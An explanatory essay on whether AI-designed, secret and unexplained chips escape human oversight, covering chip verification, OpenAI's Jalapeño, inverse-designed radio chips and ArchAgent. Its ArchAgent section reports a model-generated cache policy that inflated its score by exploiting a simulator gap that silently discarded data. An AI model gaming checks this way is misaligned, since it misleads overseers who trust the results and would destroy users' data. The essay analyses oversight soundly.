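# Whether people can oversee AI-designed chips that are secret and unexplained

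## The argument, and how chips are designed and checked

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries microscopic switches, called transistors, and the wires between them. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) puts the number of transistors in one recent AMD processor at 320 billion. That is too many to draw by hand, so engineers write a description of what the chip should do, and commercial software turns it into a drawing that a factory can work from. This software is called electronic design automation, or EDA, and three companies supply the advanced tools: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

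AI has entered chip design gradually. In the early 2020s, makers of chip-design software added machine learning that searched for better arrangements of circuits people had already designed, and by 2024 Synopsys and Cadence were reporting hundreds of finished designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Language models now also write and revise circuit descriptions. AI did nearly everything after the specification for Redwood, a processor from the start-up Architect Labs that has not yet been manufactured. Some AI designs, such as a Princeton group's wireless chips, follow no pattern that engineers recognise. Most AI designs belong to companies that do not publish them.

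From these facts comes an argument that such chips escape human review. In steps, it runs:

1. AI produces chip designs that no person can explain.
2. If nobody can explain a design, nobody can show that it is correct or free of unwanted functions.
3. The owners keep the designs secret, so outsiders cannot check them either.
4. Therefore people do not meaningfully oversee these chips.

The main reply is that the same is true of nearly every device already in use. Hardly anyone has seen the design of the chips in a phone or a car, or could understand it, and AI changes little about that.

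To explain a design is to say why it has the form it has and how its parts produce the result. A design is unexplained if no person can do this. Oversight is meaningful when the people who review a chip have access to what they need to see, are able to assess it, and have the power to stop or change the result. Reviewers can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. A rival's engineer could assess the design but cannot get the files. A judge might order the files but not understand them. A junior engineer at the chip's owner may have the files and the training but lack the power to delay a product launch. None of the argument's premises covers this last problem.

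The argument also doesn't specify who the "people" are. Engineers at the company that owns a design can read all of it, so for them the argument depends entirely on the claim that a design can be impossible to explain and therefore impossible to check. Secrecy alone is enough to keep customers, regulators and courts from checking a design, even a simple one. The argument could therefore conclude that nobody oversees these chips, or only that nobody outside the owner does, and evidence for the weaker conclusion doesn't support the stronger one.

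Jenna Burrell, who studies how people live with algorithms, distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning in a 2016 article in *Big Data & Society*. The first is secrecy that a company or state creates on purpose. The second comes from readers' lack of technical training. The third comes from the system itself, whose scale and mathematics do not fit human reasoning even when everything is disclosed. Disclosure cures secrecy, and a hired expert makes up for missing training, but neither helps with a system that even the best expert cannot follow. The argument about chips combines secrecy with the opacity of the system but leaves out lack of training, which is probably the most common obstacle. Even when people have designed a processor entirely themselves, most legislators can't understand its code at all, and most programmers understand little of it.

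### From specification to silicon

Whether a person can judge a chip depends on which version of the design they have. A design takes several forms before the chip is made, each more detailed and harder to read than the last. Wong and colleagues count thirteen stages from planning to mass production, though in practice the stages overlap and later ones can lead back to earlier ones.

Chip design begins with a specification of what the chip must do. Planners set targets for speed, power, area and cost, and architects then decide how many processing units the chip will have, how much memory, and how wide the connections between them will be. The specification consists of prose, tables and diagrams that a trained reader can work through. AI tools already help to compare the alternatives. Wong and colleagues explain that the job suits these tools because a program can score each candidate on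 power, performance and area, which gives the search a clear target. The specification is the most important document for oversight because engineers check everything later against it, directly or indirectly. However, a chip may also have an unspecified function, something it can do that the specification does not mention, and engineers then have nothing to check that function against.

Next, engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how values move from one storage cell to another at each tick of the circuit's clock and what arithmetic or logic they pass through on the way. For example, a line might specify that a counter goes up by one on every tick unless a reset signal is on. Most engineering hours in a chip project go into writing and testing this code. It is the last form of the chip that people write and the last they can read easily, although no one person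 reads it all. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the RTL code in a modern system chip is the company's own. The rest is blocks that the company reuses or licenses from firms such as Arm, with the vendor's assurance that they work.

Language models are now used at this stage too. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a model drafts RTL code from a plain-language specification, runs it through a compiler and a simulator, and repairs it when these tools report an error. The resulting code is in the same language that engineers use, so a reviewer can read it line by line, which no one can do with the internals of the model that wrote it.

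Verification, the check before manufacture that a design does what its specification says, takes up to 70% of a project's effort. It is mostly done by simulation. A test program feeds the design random inputs within legal bounds, a reference model computes the correct outputs, and software flags every mismatch. Simulation can't test every possible input for all but the smallest circuits. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

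Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input, so engineers don't have to test each one. For instance, an engineer might state that ordinary software can never write to a register reserved for privileged software. The tool then either proves this or produces a counterexample showing how it fails. The proof engines run out of capacity on large blocks that handle wide streams of data, so teams prove selected properties of selected blocks and simulate the whole chip.

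Engineers decide when to stop testing by measuring coverage, the share of the code or of a list of behaviours that the tests have exercised. They check whether every line has run, whether every signal has switched from 0 to 1 and back, and whether the awkward combinations on the list have occurred. Wong and colleagues note that the last tenth of the listed cases can take weeks of work. When the team has met its coverage targets and no serious bug remains open, it freezes the RTL code, and any later change has to go through a formal procedure and fresh checks. Tests can reach full coverage and still miss behaviours that nobody thought to list.

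A reviewer at this stage mainly reads the test plan, the stated properties and the coverage figures, which are all much shorter than the design. AI is also used at this stage. Zang and colleagues' survey describes agents that write test plans from specifications, propose properties to prove, and trace failures to particular lines of code.

After the freeze, software does most of the design work. A synthesis tool translates the RTL code into logic gates, the elementary circuits that combine ones and zeros. It tries thousands of alternatives, choosing gates from a library that contains tens of thousands of ready-made cells for the newest factory processes. The output is a list of gates and the connections between them. Anyone with the file can read a single line, but nobody can make sense of the whole list for a large chip. Engineers therefore rely on equivalence checking, which proves that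 the gates and the RTL code always give the same outputs for the same inputs. They repeat the check after each later transformation, because any of the tools may have introduced an error.

Synopsys released the first commercial synthesis tool in 1987, so for nearly forty years engineers have manufactured circuits that no one has read from end to end. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that engineers know what a synthesis tool does and could reconstruct why it used a given gate. But that answer means accepting that the safeguard for this step was always a proof about the circuit rather than a person reading it.

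Other tools then place the gates and run the wires, which in a high-end AI processor may take nineteen layers of metal. The result is the layout, the geometric drawing the factory works from. An engineer can open it in a viewer that gives each layer a colour, judge where the large blocks sit, and zoom in on a trouble spot. Machine learning has been used longer for layout than for RTL code. Google's AlphaChip, a system that learns by trial and reward, arranges blocks on the chip but doesn't determine what they do. Tom's Hardware reports that Google DeepMind said in 2024 that the company had used AlphaChip for three generations of its TPU processors.

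Before the design goes to the factory, it must pass sign-off, a final set of standard checks. Software tests the layout against the factory's thousands of geometric rules, which can fill more than a thousand pages. It also checks that the wiring matches the list of gates, that every signal arrives on time, and that enough power reaches every transistor. People read the reports and decide what to do about each violation.

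Zang and colleagues base much of their case for AI in chip design on a loop in which the model proposes a change, conventional tools accept or reject it, and the model uses the error log to guide its next attempt. A model that guesses badly wastes time, but the tools reject its bad guesses. In the same survey, they also say that correctness is not enough. They call an AI fix that cures a timing fault without any justification "professionally unacceptable", and want agents to provide a record of their reasoning together with formal properties that a machine can prove. They even propose to count formal verification as a form of explanation. That stretches the word, since a proof that a circuit is correct does not explain why it was designed that way. But the proposal does show that these engineers would dispute the argument's step from "nobody can explain it" to "nobody can show that it is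 correct".

Tape-out is the handover of the finished layout to the factory. Before tape-out, a change takes engineering time. Afterwards, it may also require a new set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit, which cost tens of millions of dollars a set for an advanced chip, and delay the chip by months. Anyone with the power to stop a chip would therefore do better to use it before tape-out. Zang and colleagues, writing around the end of 2025, knew of no industrial chip that a language-model agent had taken to tape-out without people. Factories also keep secrets from designers, who receive rules and electrical models under a non-disclosure agreement. Even the largest customers never see the manufacturing recipe.

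The first chips usually come back after eight to twelve weeks. Engineers run them on test boards, look for faults, and often order a revised version. Each version is called a stepping, and the first, A0, rarely goes into production. In the factory, test equipment then applies stored patterns of signals to every chip and records whether it passes. Someone who has only the finished chip and no laboratory equipment can observe little beyond its inputs and outputs.

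### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the best-documented case of AI's role in this work on a chip that has been manufactured. It is a processor for inference, which means running a trained language model to answer users. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced it on 24 June 2026. OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom contributed the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica handled the boards and racks.

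Jalapeño's architecture existed as a concept in late 2024, according to the slides in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that engineers began the RTL code in February 2025, the design taped out in November, and the first silicon arrived in May 2026. The "nine months" in OpenAI's publicity is the time from the first RTL code to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) counts from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI was still hiring the team, and gets about sixteen months. Richard Ho, who heads hardware at OpenAI, said in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the process usually takes 18 months to two years, often with an older design to build on. Jalapeño had no older design to build on, and most of its RTL code was new.

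In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits AI with three kinds of help before tape-out: exploring ways to implement the design, shortening the measurement and verification loops, and improving the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI gives numbers only for the arithmetic circuits. The models started from human-designed circuits, and OpenAI measured the results against them.

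| Circuit | What it does | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | multiplies two numbers in a 16-bit format common in AI | 56% |
| FP4 dot-product block | multiplies two lists of 4-bit numbers pair by pair and adds up the products | 21% |
| FP32 accumulator | keeps a running total in 32-bit numbers | 10% |
| Matrix unit | carries out the large matrix multiplications of a language model | 10% less area |
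| SIMD unit | applies one operation to many numbers at once | 8% less area |

The 56% figure has been repeated most widely, but it is unclear what it measures. Reports from Hot Chips, the industry conference where OpenAI presented the figures in August, describe gains in "PPA", which combines power, performance and area, without saying how much belongs to each. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI did not clarify the manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind the area savings. A large gain on one multiplier also does not produce an equally large gain across the chip. The matrix unit, which contains many such circuits, shrank by a tenth.

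In a November 2026 post, OpenAI put the saving in the vector unit at about 13% of the area of the unit's logic cells. In August it had given 8% for the SIMD unit. If the two names mean the same block, the estimates do not agree. OpenAI also wrote in the post that the AI work began in early 2025, with the model o3-mini. Ho said in his interview that they started in November 2025, but that date is very unlikely to be right for the design work because the tape-out was that month.

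On the public evidence, Jalapeño is a weak example of an unexplained design, because the changes described in the November post sound ordinary. The models found hardware that two functions could share, and they reduced intermediate storage by dividing calculations differently between the steps of a pipeline. One redesigned multiplier took about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An engineer can state what each of these changes does and why it helps. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the company's podcast that he did not think any of the optimisations were beyond human designers, though they would have needed weeks longer to find them. He has an interest in reassuring people, but he has at least as strong an interest in boasting, which would have favoured the opposite claim.

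Suppose that no one could explain the multiplier. Its two 16-bit inputs have 2^32 possible pairs, about 4.3 billion. A program that tested a million pairs a second could check them all in 72 minutes. This would show whether the circuit multiplies correctly, even if no one understood it, provided that its output depends only on those two numbers. Engineers need a proof for the accumulator, because it adds two 32-bit numbers, and testing every pair would take 585 years even at a billion pairs a second. OpenAI has described such checks for related work on AMD's graphics processors, where its model rewrote RTL code for gains of up to 14% and used Synopsys tools to verify that every rewrite preserved the block's behaviour. AMD has sent some of those changes to the factory.

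People still decided what kind of chip to build. They chose to design it for inference, and to use one balanced chip for every phase of a request instead of combining several specialised ones. They gave it 64 processing slices, each with its own share of memory. They also left out newer techniques such as stacking chips in three dimensions, one of the choices Ho called "pragmatic trade-offs". OpenAI has never said that AI invented the architecture, and Ho repeatedly mentioned in the interview the engineers who guided the models.

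OpenAI said in its Hot Chips slides that the specification converged during the design work. ServeTheHome noted from the talk that major changes were still being made up to the day of the RTL freeze, after which the design could no longer change freely. AI presumably saved the most time during this kind of fast iteration. But fast iteration also makes a reviewer's job harder, because verification checks a design against its specification, and this specification kept changing until the freeze.

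Ho said that OpenAI used the standard commercial tools for sign-off, the final checks, because it wanted to be sure that the results were correct and because "There's no real alternative today". This is reassuring about part of the problem. Sign-off tools of the kind Ho described confirm that signals arrive on time and interfere with one another no more than they should. His statement does not cover verification, which happens months earlier and checks that the RTL code does what the specification asks and nothing else. Verification is among the tasks that OpenAI says AI helped to speed up.

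Most of what the companies have not disclosed is what a reviewer would ask for first. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* pointed out that at the launch in June they had not said which engineering tasks AI assisted. The posts of August and November supplied much of that information, but OpenAI's posts of June and August contain no RTL code, test plan or coverage figures. According to Tom's Hardware, AI helped to fit some circuitry into a part of the chip where it would not otherwise have fitted, and OpenAI would not say what circuitry. OpenAI also has not explained why there are exactly 64 slices. As far as anyone knows, a human made that choice, and somebody at OpenAI can surely give the reason. To an outsider, though, the choice is as opaque as anything the models did, which illustrates Burrell's point about secrecy.

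Outsiders have had one close look at the chip, when OpenAI invited Shan and colleagues to its laboratory. They watched it run a public speed benchmark and confirmed that its scores on a set of mathematics problems matched those from Nvidia's chips. They say that OpenAI supplied all the performance figures. The visit is good evidence that the chip works on those tasks, but it gives no evidence about what else the chip can do. Shan and colleagues also learned that a revised version, B0, was already in the factory and would deliver roughly 25% more performance per watt. Tom's Hardware suspected that such a large improvement meant there were oversights in the first version, but could only guess whether the engineers or the AI had made them.

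## What it means that nobody understands a design

The best-known evidence that people cannot explain AI's chip designs comes from wireless chips that engineers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras described in December 2024. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, said of the patterns on the chips, "Humans cannot really understand them." Live Science quoted the remark in its headline, *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*.

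The remark that nobody understands a design could mean that nobody knows its rationale (why it has this form), that nobody can trace its mechanism (how its parts produce the result), or that nobody can predict its behaviour. People often have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Psychiatrists know what lithium does for patients with bipolar disorder but are still unsure how it works. An engineer who inherits an old processor may be able to trace every gate in a circuit that delays a signal by three clock ticks, yet never learn why a predecessor wanted the delay.

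The argument's first premise is easiest to support if it means that nobody knows why a design has the form it does. But the next step, that nobody can show an unexplained design to be correct, depends much more on whether people can tell what the design does. A reviewer who has no idea why a filter has its shape can still measure which signals it lets through.

### The Princeton chips

5G phones and car radars use chips that send and receive radio signals at tens of billions of cycles a second. At these frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal less than a millimetre across affects the signal. Engineers usually start from shapes they know, such as spirals and straight lines, and adjust the dimensions until the circuit performs. Sengupta calls the chips "fundamentally handcrafted" in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*.

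In inverse design, an engineer states the desired behaviour and a program searches for a shape that has it. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to metal structures of arbitrary shape and to complete circuits containing them.

*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes a program that treats a small square of the chip as a grid of pixels, each either metal or empty. The squares ranged from 200 micrometres a side, drawn as 10 by 10 pixels, to 500 micrometres, drawn as 25 by 25. The larger grid allows 2^625 patterns, or about 10^188. If there were one computer for every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10^80 of them, and each had tested a billion patterns a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered less than one part in 10^81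 of the patterns.

Accurately calculating how even one pattern behaves takes a while, because the software has to solve the equations of electromagnetism for the whole structure. The group therefore ran these calculations on a set of example patterns and trained neural networks on the results, one for each grid size. Given a pattern, a network predicts how much of a signal entering at one point comes back, how much leaves at each of the other points, and how much the structure radiates. The predictions are approximate but very fast. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) applies the same approach to a 15-by-15 grid and reports predictions in under a millisecond.

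An evolutionary search then starts with 4,000 random patterns and uses the network to estimate how each would behave. It keeps those that come closest to the target, changes them at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeats. For a 300-micrometre square this took about six minutes, about 5,000 times faster than the 21 days needed with traditional methods. The search tests so few of the possible patterns that nobody can say its result is the best one, only that it is good enough.

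The group had a handful of the designs manufactured, and the chips performed much as the networks had predicted. Live Science reports that they outperformed existing designs, but also that many of the program's designs did not work, and that Sengupta spoke of pitfalls "that still require human designers to correct". The article does not give a failure rate. Engineers could tell the working designs from the failures because the target was a behaviour they could calculate or measure, so these chips are poor evidence that nobody can predict what an AI design will do.

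Engineers can also partly inspect how these designs work. The laws of electromagnetism apply to an irregular pattern just as they do to a spiral, and simulation software can plot the current and the field at every point. Experimenters can also measure the field in a real device, and *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) describes such measurements on a filter. But the plots don't divide the pattern into parts with separate functions. An engineer can point to the coil that stores magnetic energy in a hand-drawn circuit and the gap that stores charge, but a single patch of metal in a pixel pattern may do a little of both, and its effect may depend on patches far away.

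Nobody can give a reason for a pixel pattern except that it scored well. The designer of a hand-drawn filter, by contrast, might say that the spiral has four turns because three gave too little inductance. An engineer could learn a little more about a pixel pattern by flipping each pixel in turn and recording how the score changes. On a 15-by-15 grid, a network that needs less than a millisecond per estimate could score all 225 flips in under a quarter of a second. This would show which pixels matter, but it would not give the engineer a principle to reuse in the next design.

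Some of a design's structure may have no reason behind it. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET*, which concerns transistors made from atom-thin materials, notes that several different structures can give the same performance. In such cases, the structure a search finds may depend on little more than its random starting point.

Unexplained chip layouts don't come only from neural networks, whose internal calculations nobody can follow. Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi of the University of Southern California get equally strange layouts without one, and a commercial factory has made their chips. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes their method. The program starts from a readable shape such as a spiral and adds or removes a pixel of metal on one of up to seven layers. It then simulates the whole circuit, keeps the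 change if performance improved, and undoes it if not. Anyone can understand this procedure, but Chenna says "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Hashemi, who has designed such chips by hand for nearly 30 years, says he can't explain it either, "at this time".

Sengupta's group has moved on from the 2024 method. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) summarises an article by Sengupta about a program that learned by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. The program now produces a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. Engineers have also used inverse design on chips that carry light. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reports on mirrors about 11 micrometres long that reflect up to 98.5% of the incoming light. Here too, the performance was measured but the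 rationale for the design is missing. Toby Bi, who designed the mirrors with colleagues, said the optimisation finds a structure that is "often one no human would have drawn".

### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a much stranger circuit, which had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment. It used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite. An evolutionary program loaded each candidate circuit onto a 10-by-10 corner of the real chip, played it half-second bursts of both tones, and scored the output. Thompson supplied no clock to keep the circuit in step, so the program could use any physical behaviour of the transistors that helped.

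The winning circuit was nearly perfect at the task and far smaller than a conventional one. Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a magazine article about Thompson's experiments, describes "a lean, mean machine that nobody understands". The circuit worked less well on another chip of the same model, and the frequencies it separated changed with temperature. Some cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet the output became unreliable when Thompson held them at a constant value.

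That was true until Thompson and Layzell analyzed the tone circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They held cells constant to find which ones mattered, redrew those as ordinary logic, and found three connected sections. Whenever the input was high, the feedback loops settled within 20 billionths of a second, and after that nothing in the circuit changed. Power measurements and a detector they built to catch very short pulses supported this. Yet when the input fell, the output responded correctly to whether the pulse had lasted 50 or 500 microseconds, even though the circuit had been idle for nearly all of that time.

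The record of the evolutionary run helped Thompson and Layzell, who found in it the first ancestor that had reacted to the frequency at all. After each pulse, this ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. One section of the final circuit did something similar, and the other two turned the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay beside the path of these signals and altered their timing. Thompson and Layzell still could not explain how the idle chip retained the length of the pulse. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged, but neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect.

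They also judged it highly unlikely that such a circuit would run well for a long time and then suddenly malfunction, because each pulse forced the whole circuit back into the same logical state. They could give this assurance, which a user would want, without knowing the whole mechanism.

Analysis does not always get this far. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes a 2002 paper by Layzell and Jon Bird on circuits they had evolved to oscillate. Even the circuits that used no outlandish tricks were hard to explain. The tone circuit was also small, with at most a hundred cells, and two researchers studied it more closely than any company could study every block of a commercial chip.

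In a 2009 article in *Synthese* about computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements that matter for judging it. He called it essentially opaque if the person never could know them, given the kind of being they are. Thompson's circuit was opaque in 1996 and considerably less so three years later. The premise that no person *can* explain AI designs is true only if the designs are essentially opaque, at least to human minds with ordinary amounts of time. Hashemi claims less than that by saying "at this time", and so does Chenna, who says they have no explanation. Sengupta's "cannot" is stronger, but it is a remark to the press, and nobody has shown that the patterns cannot be explained.

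Thompson's program also differed from the newer ones in that it tested candidate circuits on one piece of silicon and could exploit that chip's quirks. A program that works with simulated physics can exploit only what the simulator contains, so its designs have a better chance of working on another chip. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* says that its inverse-designed devices keep performing well under small manufacturing variations. However, a simulator may include effects that don't exist in reality, and a design could exploit those too.

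### A design that people can read

People can see how some AI designs work. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, and Google that designs cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor may need again soon, and a replacement policy decides which block of data to discard when the cache is full. The system uses language models to rewrite the code of these policies, runs each version in a processor simulator, and feeds the best ones back for further changes.

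ArchAgent started from Mockingjay, the best policy that people had written for the standard tests. Mockingjay estimates when the program will next need each block and throws out the one with the longest wait. In 18 days ArchAgent produced Policy31, which made the simulated processor 0.9% faster than Mockingjay did. The gain is small, but human researchers have also been making small gains on this problem.

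An engineer can read Policy31 and say what its pieces do. One piece, Hawks and Doves, gives every block a counter that rises, up to three, as the program uses the block, and blocks with a higher count stay in the cache longer. According to a comment in the published code, the counter is there to make frequently used blocks "stickier". Another piece makes the cache less likely to admit new data when it is already missing many requests.

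A sensible reason in a comment may still be the wrong explanation for the gain, so Gupta and colleagues switched the new pieces on one at a time and measured the effect. Hawks and Doves and the rule about admitting new data together accounted for most of the gain. Two other pieces, whose purposes sound just as reasonable, added very little, and only in combination with everything else. The researchers did this by hand and expect it to remain a bottleneck.

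Policy31 is readable partly because the researchers insisted on it. Some early policies had thousands of changed lines and were hard to understand. Gupta and colleagues asked for shorter code, penalised long answers in the scoring, and had a checker discard versions that exceeded the limit. They report that this made the results much easier to explain. Nobody asked for readable pixel patterns, which were scored only on their electrical behaviour. Some of the mystery in AI designs therefore comes from what people chose to ask for, though it is unclear how much requiring readable patterns would reduce performance.

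A good score can also hide a serious fault. Policy12 appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4%, several times the genuine margin achieved later. It let some data bypass the cache on its way to main memory, which the simulator did not support, so the data vanished and the simulated processor saved the work of storing it. The simulator had a check against this, but the researchers had been running a faster version that left it out. The simulator also does not test whether results are correct, so it could not detect the loss. In a real computer, the policy would have destroyed users' data. Someone who reads the code can at least find where it bypasses the cache.

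ArchAgent's policies exist as software models, and people still had to check that hardware could carry them out. People also shaped the search. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, speaks of "a lot of human guidance" in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. The project continues with *ArchAgent v2* (2026), which applies the approach to prefetching, the practice of loading data before a program uses it.

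People easily confuse whether a chip's design can be understood with whether the program that produced it can be. Chenna's procedure for the Southern California chips is transparent, but its layouts are obscure. ArchAgent is the reverse case, because its language models are obscure but the code they write is readable. To know whether a person can review a chip, one has to look at the chip's design, since the kind of program that produced it reveals very little about this.

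In a 2020 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Kathleen Creel divided transparency in computer systems into three kinds: knowing the algorithm the whole system follows, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened when the code ran on a particular machine with particular data. She was writing about software, but the division also fits circuits well. Thompson had the complete list of settings for his chip but didn't know what that piece of silicon did with them. Likewise, a pixel pattern is a complete drawing, but it doesn't explain how the whole works.

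### Software that nobody could follow before

Engineers in the field object that chip design has looked like this for decades. Igor Markov, a long-time researcher in electronic design automation (EDA), told Tom's Hardware that "EDA has always been a type of AI, because it automated what people did." People once regarded finding the shortest path for a wire as a distinctly human skill, he said, and it is now undergraduate coursework. Placement software routinely beats human designers, and logic synthesis, which people once thought too abstract to automate, uses simple loops and conditions.

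Wireless chip design was not very transparent before AI either. According to Live Science, conventional wireless chips are often too complex for a person to understand fully, and designers reuse templates because they worked last time. If so, AI replaced shapes engineers found familiar, which is a smaller loss than replacing shapes they understood. Uday Khankhoje of IIT Madras, a co-author of the 2024 paper, said that the new designs "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition", but people use rules of thumb when they lack a full explanation.

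Synthesis tools have produced unread results since the 1980s, so the objection defeats the claim that such results are new. It is weaker against the claim that AI changes where the unread part of a design begins. A reviewer puzzled by a group of gates from a synthesis tool can trace them to the original lines of RTL code, read the names and comments there, and ask the person who wrote the code. The pixel patterns have no equivalent of that code. A search goes directly from the specification to the finished shape, without recording what any part is meant to do. AI-written RTL code may or may not be explainable, though an engineer can give reasons for the published changes to OpenAI's Jalapeño.

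According to *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by engineers at Meta and two universities, reviewers can trace the reasons for a person's design, compare it with circuits they know, and draw on years of experience with similar ones. These methods break down when a correct design "follows no recognizable pattern". The paper gives the same cause seen in the pixel patterns. If the score rewards only correct function, speed, power and area, nothing pushes the program towards forms that people recognise. The paper also sees a benefit in this freedom, because it lets the program find circuits that no engineer would have thought of.

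Lee and colleagues also observe, without giving figures, that students and designers sometimes cannot say why a solution they got from AI works. In Humphreys's terms, such a design is opaque to them, though a more experienced colleague might be able to explain it in an afternoon. This problem probably affects far more designs at present than inverse design does.

Human designs also lose their rationale. Lee and colleagues point out that the reason for a timing exception or a power supply workaround often exists only in an engineer's memory and is lost when the engineer leaves. In the past, colleagues learned some of these reasons through code reviews and long debugging sessions. If AI does the work and nobody has written the reason down, there is no colleague to learn it from.

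They propose that designers write more thorough checks of behaviour and provide summaries that explain unfamiliar designs. The summaries will need checking too, because Policy31 contained pieces with plausible purposes but almost no effect. The checks of behaviour also have to make up for the reviewer's lack of familiarity. A reviewer who recognises a type of circuit knows how it tends to fail and looks for those failures first, but with an unfamiliar circuit, the reviewer has to work out the possible failures from scratch.

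## Whether a design nobody understands can be shown to be correct

A chip is correct if it does what its specification says. Most methods of checking this don't require anyone to explain the design, although the argument's second premise is that nobody can show an unexplained design to be correct. Engineers compare the circuit with a trusted program, a second circuit or a written rule, and look for disagreements. They can check a multiplier that a language model rewrote in the same way as one that a colleague drew. The reliability of the result depends on how many cases the comparison covers and how good the program, second circuit or rule is.

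### Trying every input

Simulation covers only the cases engineers run. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single coverage measure can establish that the testing is complete. If a circuit is small enough, engineers can avoid this problem by testing every case.

Jalapeño's BF16 multiplier is small enough to test on every possible input, since a program could check all 2^32 pairs in 72 minutes. The program would compare the circuit's result for each pair with that of a trusted reference and report any mismatch. The reference can be a program of a few lines. Each input has an eight-bit exponent and a seven-bit fraction, so a 64-bit floating-point format can hold the product of any two exactly. The reference converts both inputs to that format, multiplies them, and rounds the result back to 16 bits.

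Someone still has to get the reference right, including details such as the rule for infinity times zero. Some chips replace results that are too small for the normal format with zero, and others keep them at reduced precision. If the circuit and the reference handle these results differently, their outputs will differ millions of times, and a person has to decide which behavior is wanted. But that person can read the reference in a few minutes and doesn't have to look inside the multiplier.

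Doubling the width of the inputs squares the number of pairs, so the same test on two 32-bit numbers would take 585 years, even on a much faster machine. A company could spread the job over a thousand such machines and finish in seven months, but it would have to start again after every change to the circuit.

Memory inside a circuit makes testing harder in the same way as extra inputs. A circuit with memory can respond differently to the same inputs at different times, so a tester has to try every input with every possible state of the memory. Each storage cell doubles the number of cases. If the result of the BF16 multiplier also depended on a single 32-bit register, the 2^32 cases would become 2^64, and the 72-minute test would no longer be feasible. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a very modest processor that had 902 storage cells when Hickey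 first submitted it for manufacture. They could hold about 10^271 different combinations of values, though many of these would never occur in use.

Testers usually can't set the memory to any state they like, either. They have to find a sequence of inputs that produces that state, and the sequence may be long. A 64-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes 585 years to get from zero to its last value, so a test that starts at zero can't, in practice, reveal a fault that occurs only at that value.

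### Proving it for every input

A proof can cover all the cases without going through them one at a time. Take two small circuits with inputs a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. The first computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c). The second computes a AND (b OR c), which takes one gate fewer. An equivalence checker compares them as follows:

1. It connects both circuits to the same three inputs.
2. It adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever the two circuits' outputs differ.
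3. It passes the combined circuit to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, and asks for any inputs that make the added gate output 1.
4. The solver returns such inputs, or it proves that there are none.

The solver might begin by setting a to 0. Both circuits then output 0 whatever b and c are, which settles four of the eight cases in one step. If a is 1, both circuits reduce to b OR c, so they agree in the other four cases too. In a circuit with 64 input bits, a step like the first would settle half of the 18 billion billion cases at once.

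Now suppose a faulty tool had replaced the ordinary OR in the second circuit with an exclusive OR, which outputs 1 only if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The circuits' outputs would differ when a, b and c are all 1, and the solver would return those values. An engineer could then simulate that one case and find the fault.

If the circuits store values, the checker pairs the storage cells of one version with those of the other, treats the stored values as additional inputs, and compares only the logic between the cells. This works well for synthesis tools, which mostly leave the cells unchanged. But if a redesign moves work from one clock cycle to another, as in the Jalapeño multiplier that took one cycle instead of two, the checker has to compare the two versions over several cycles, which is harder.

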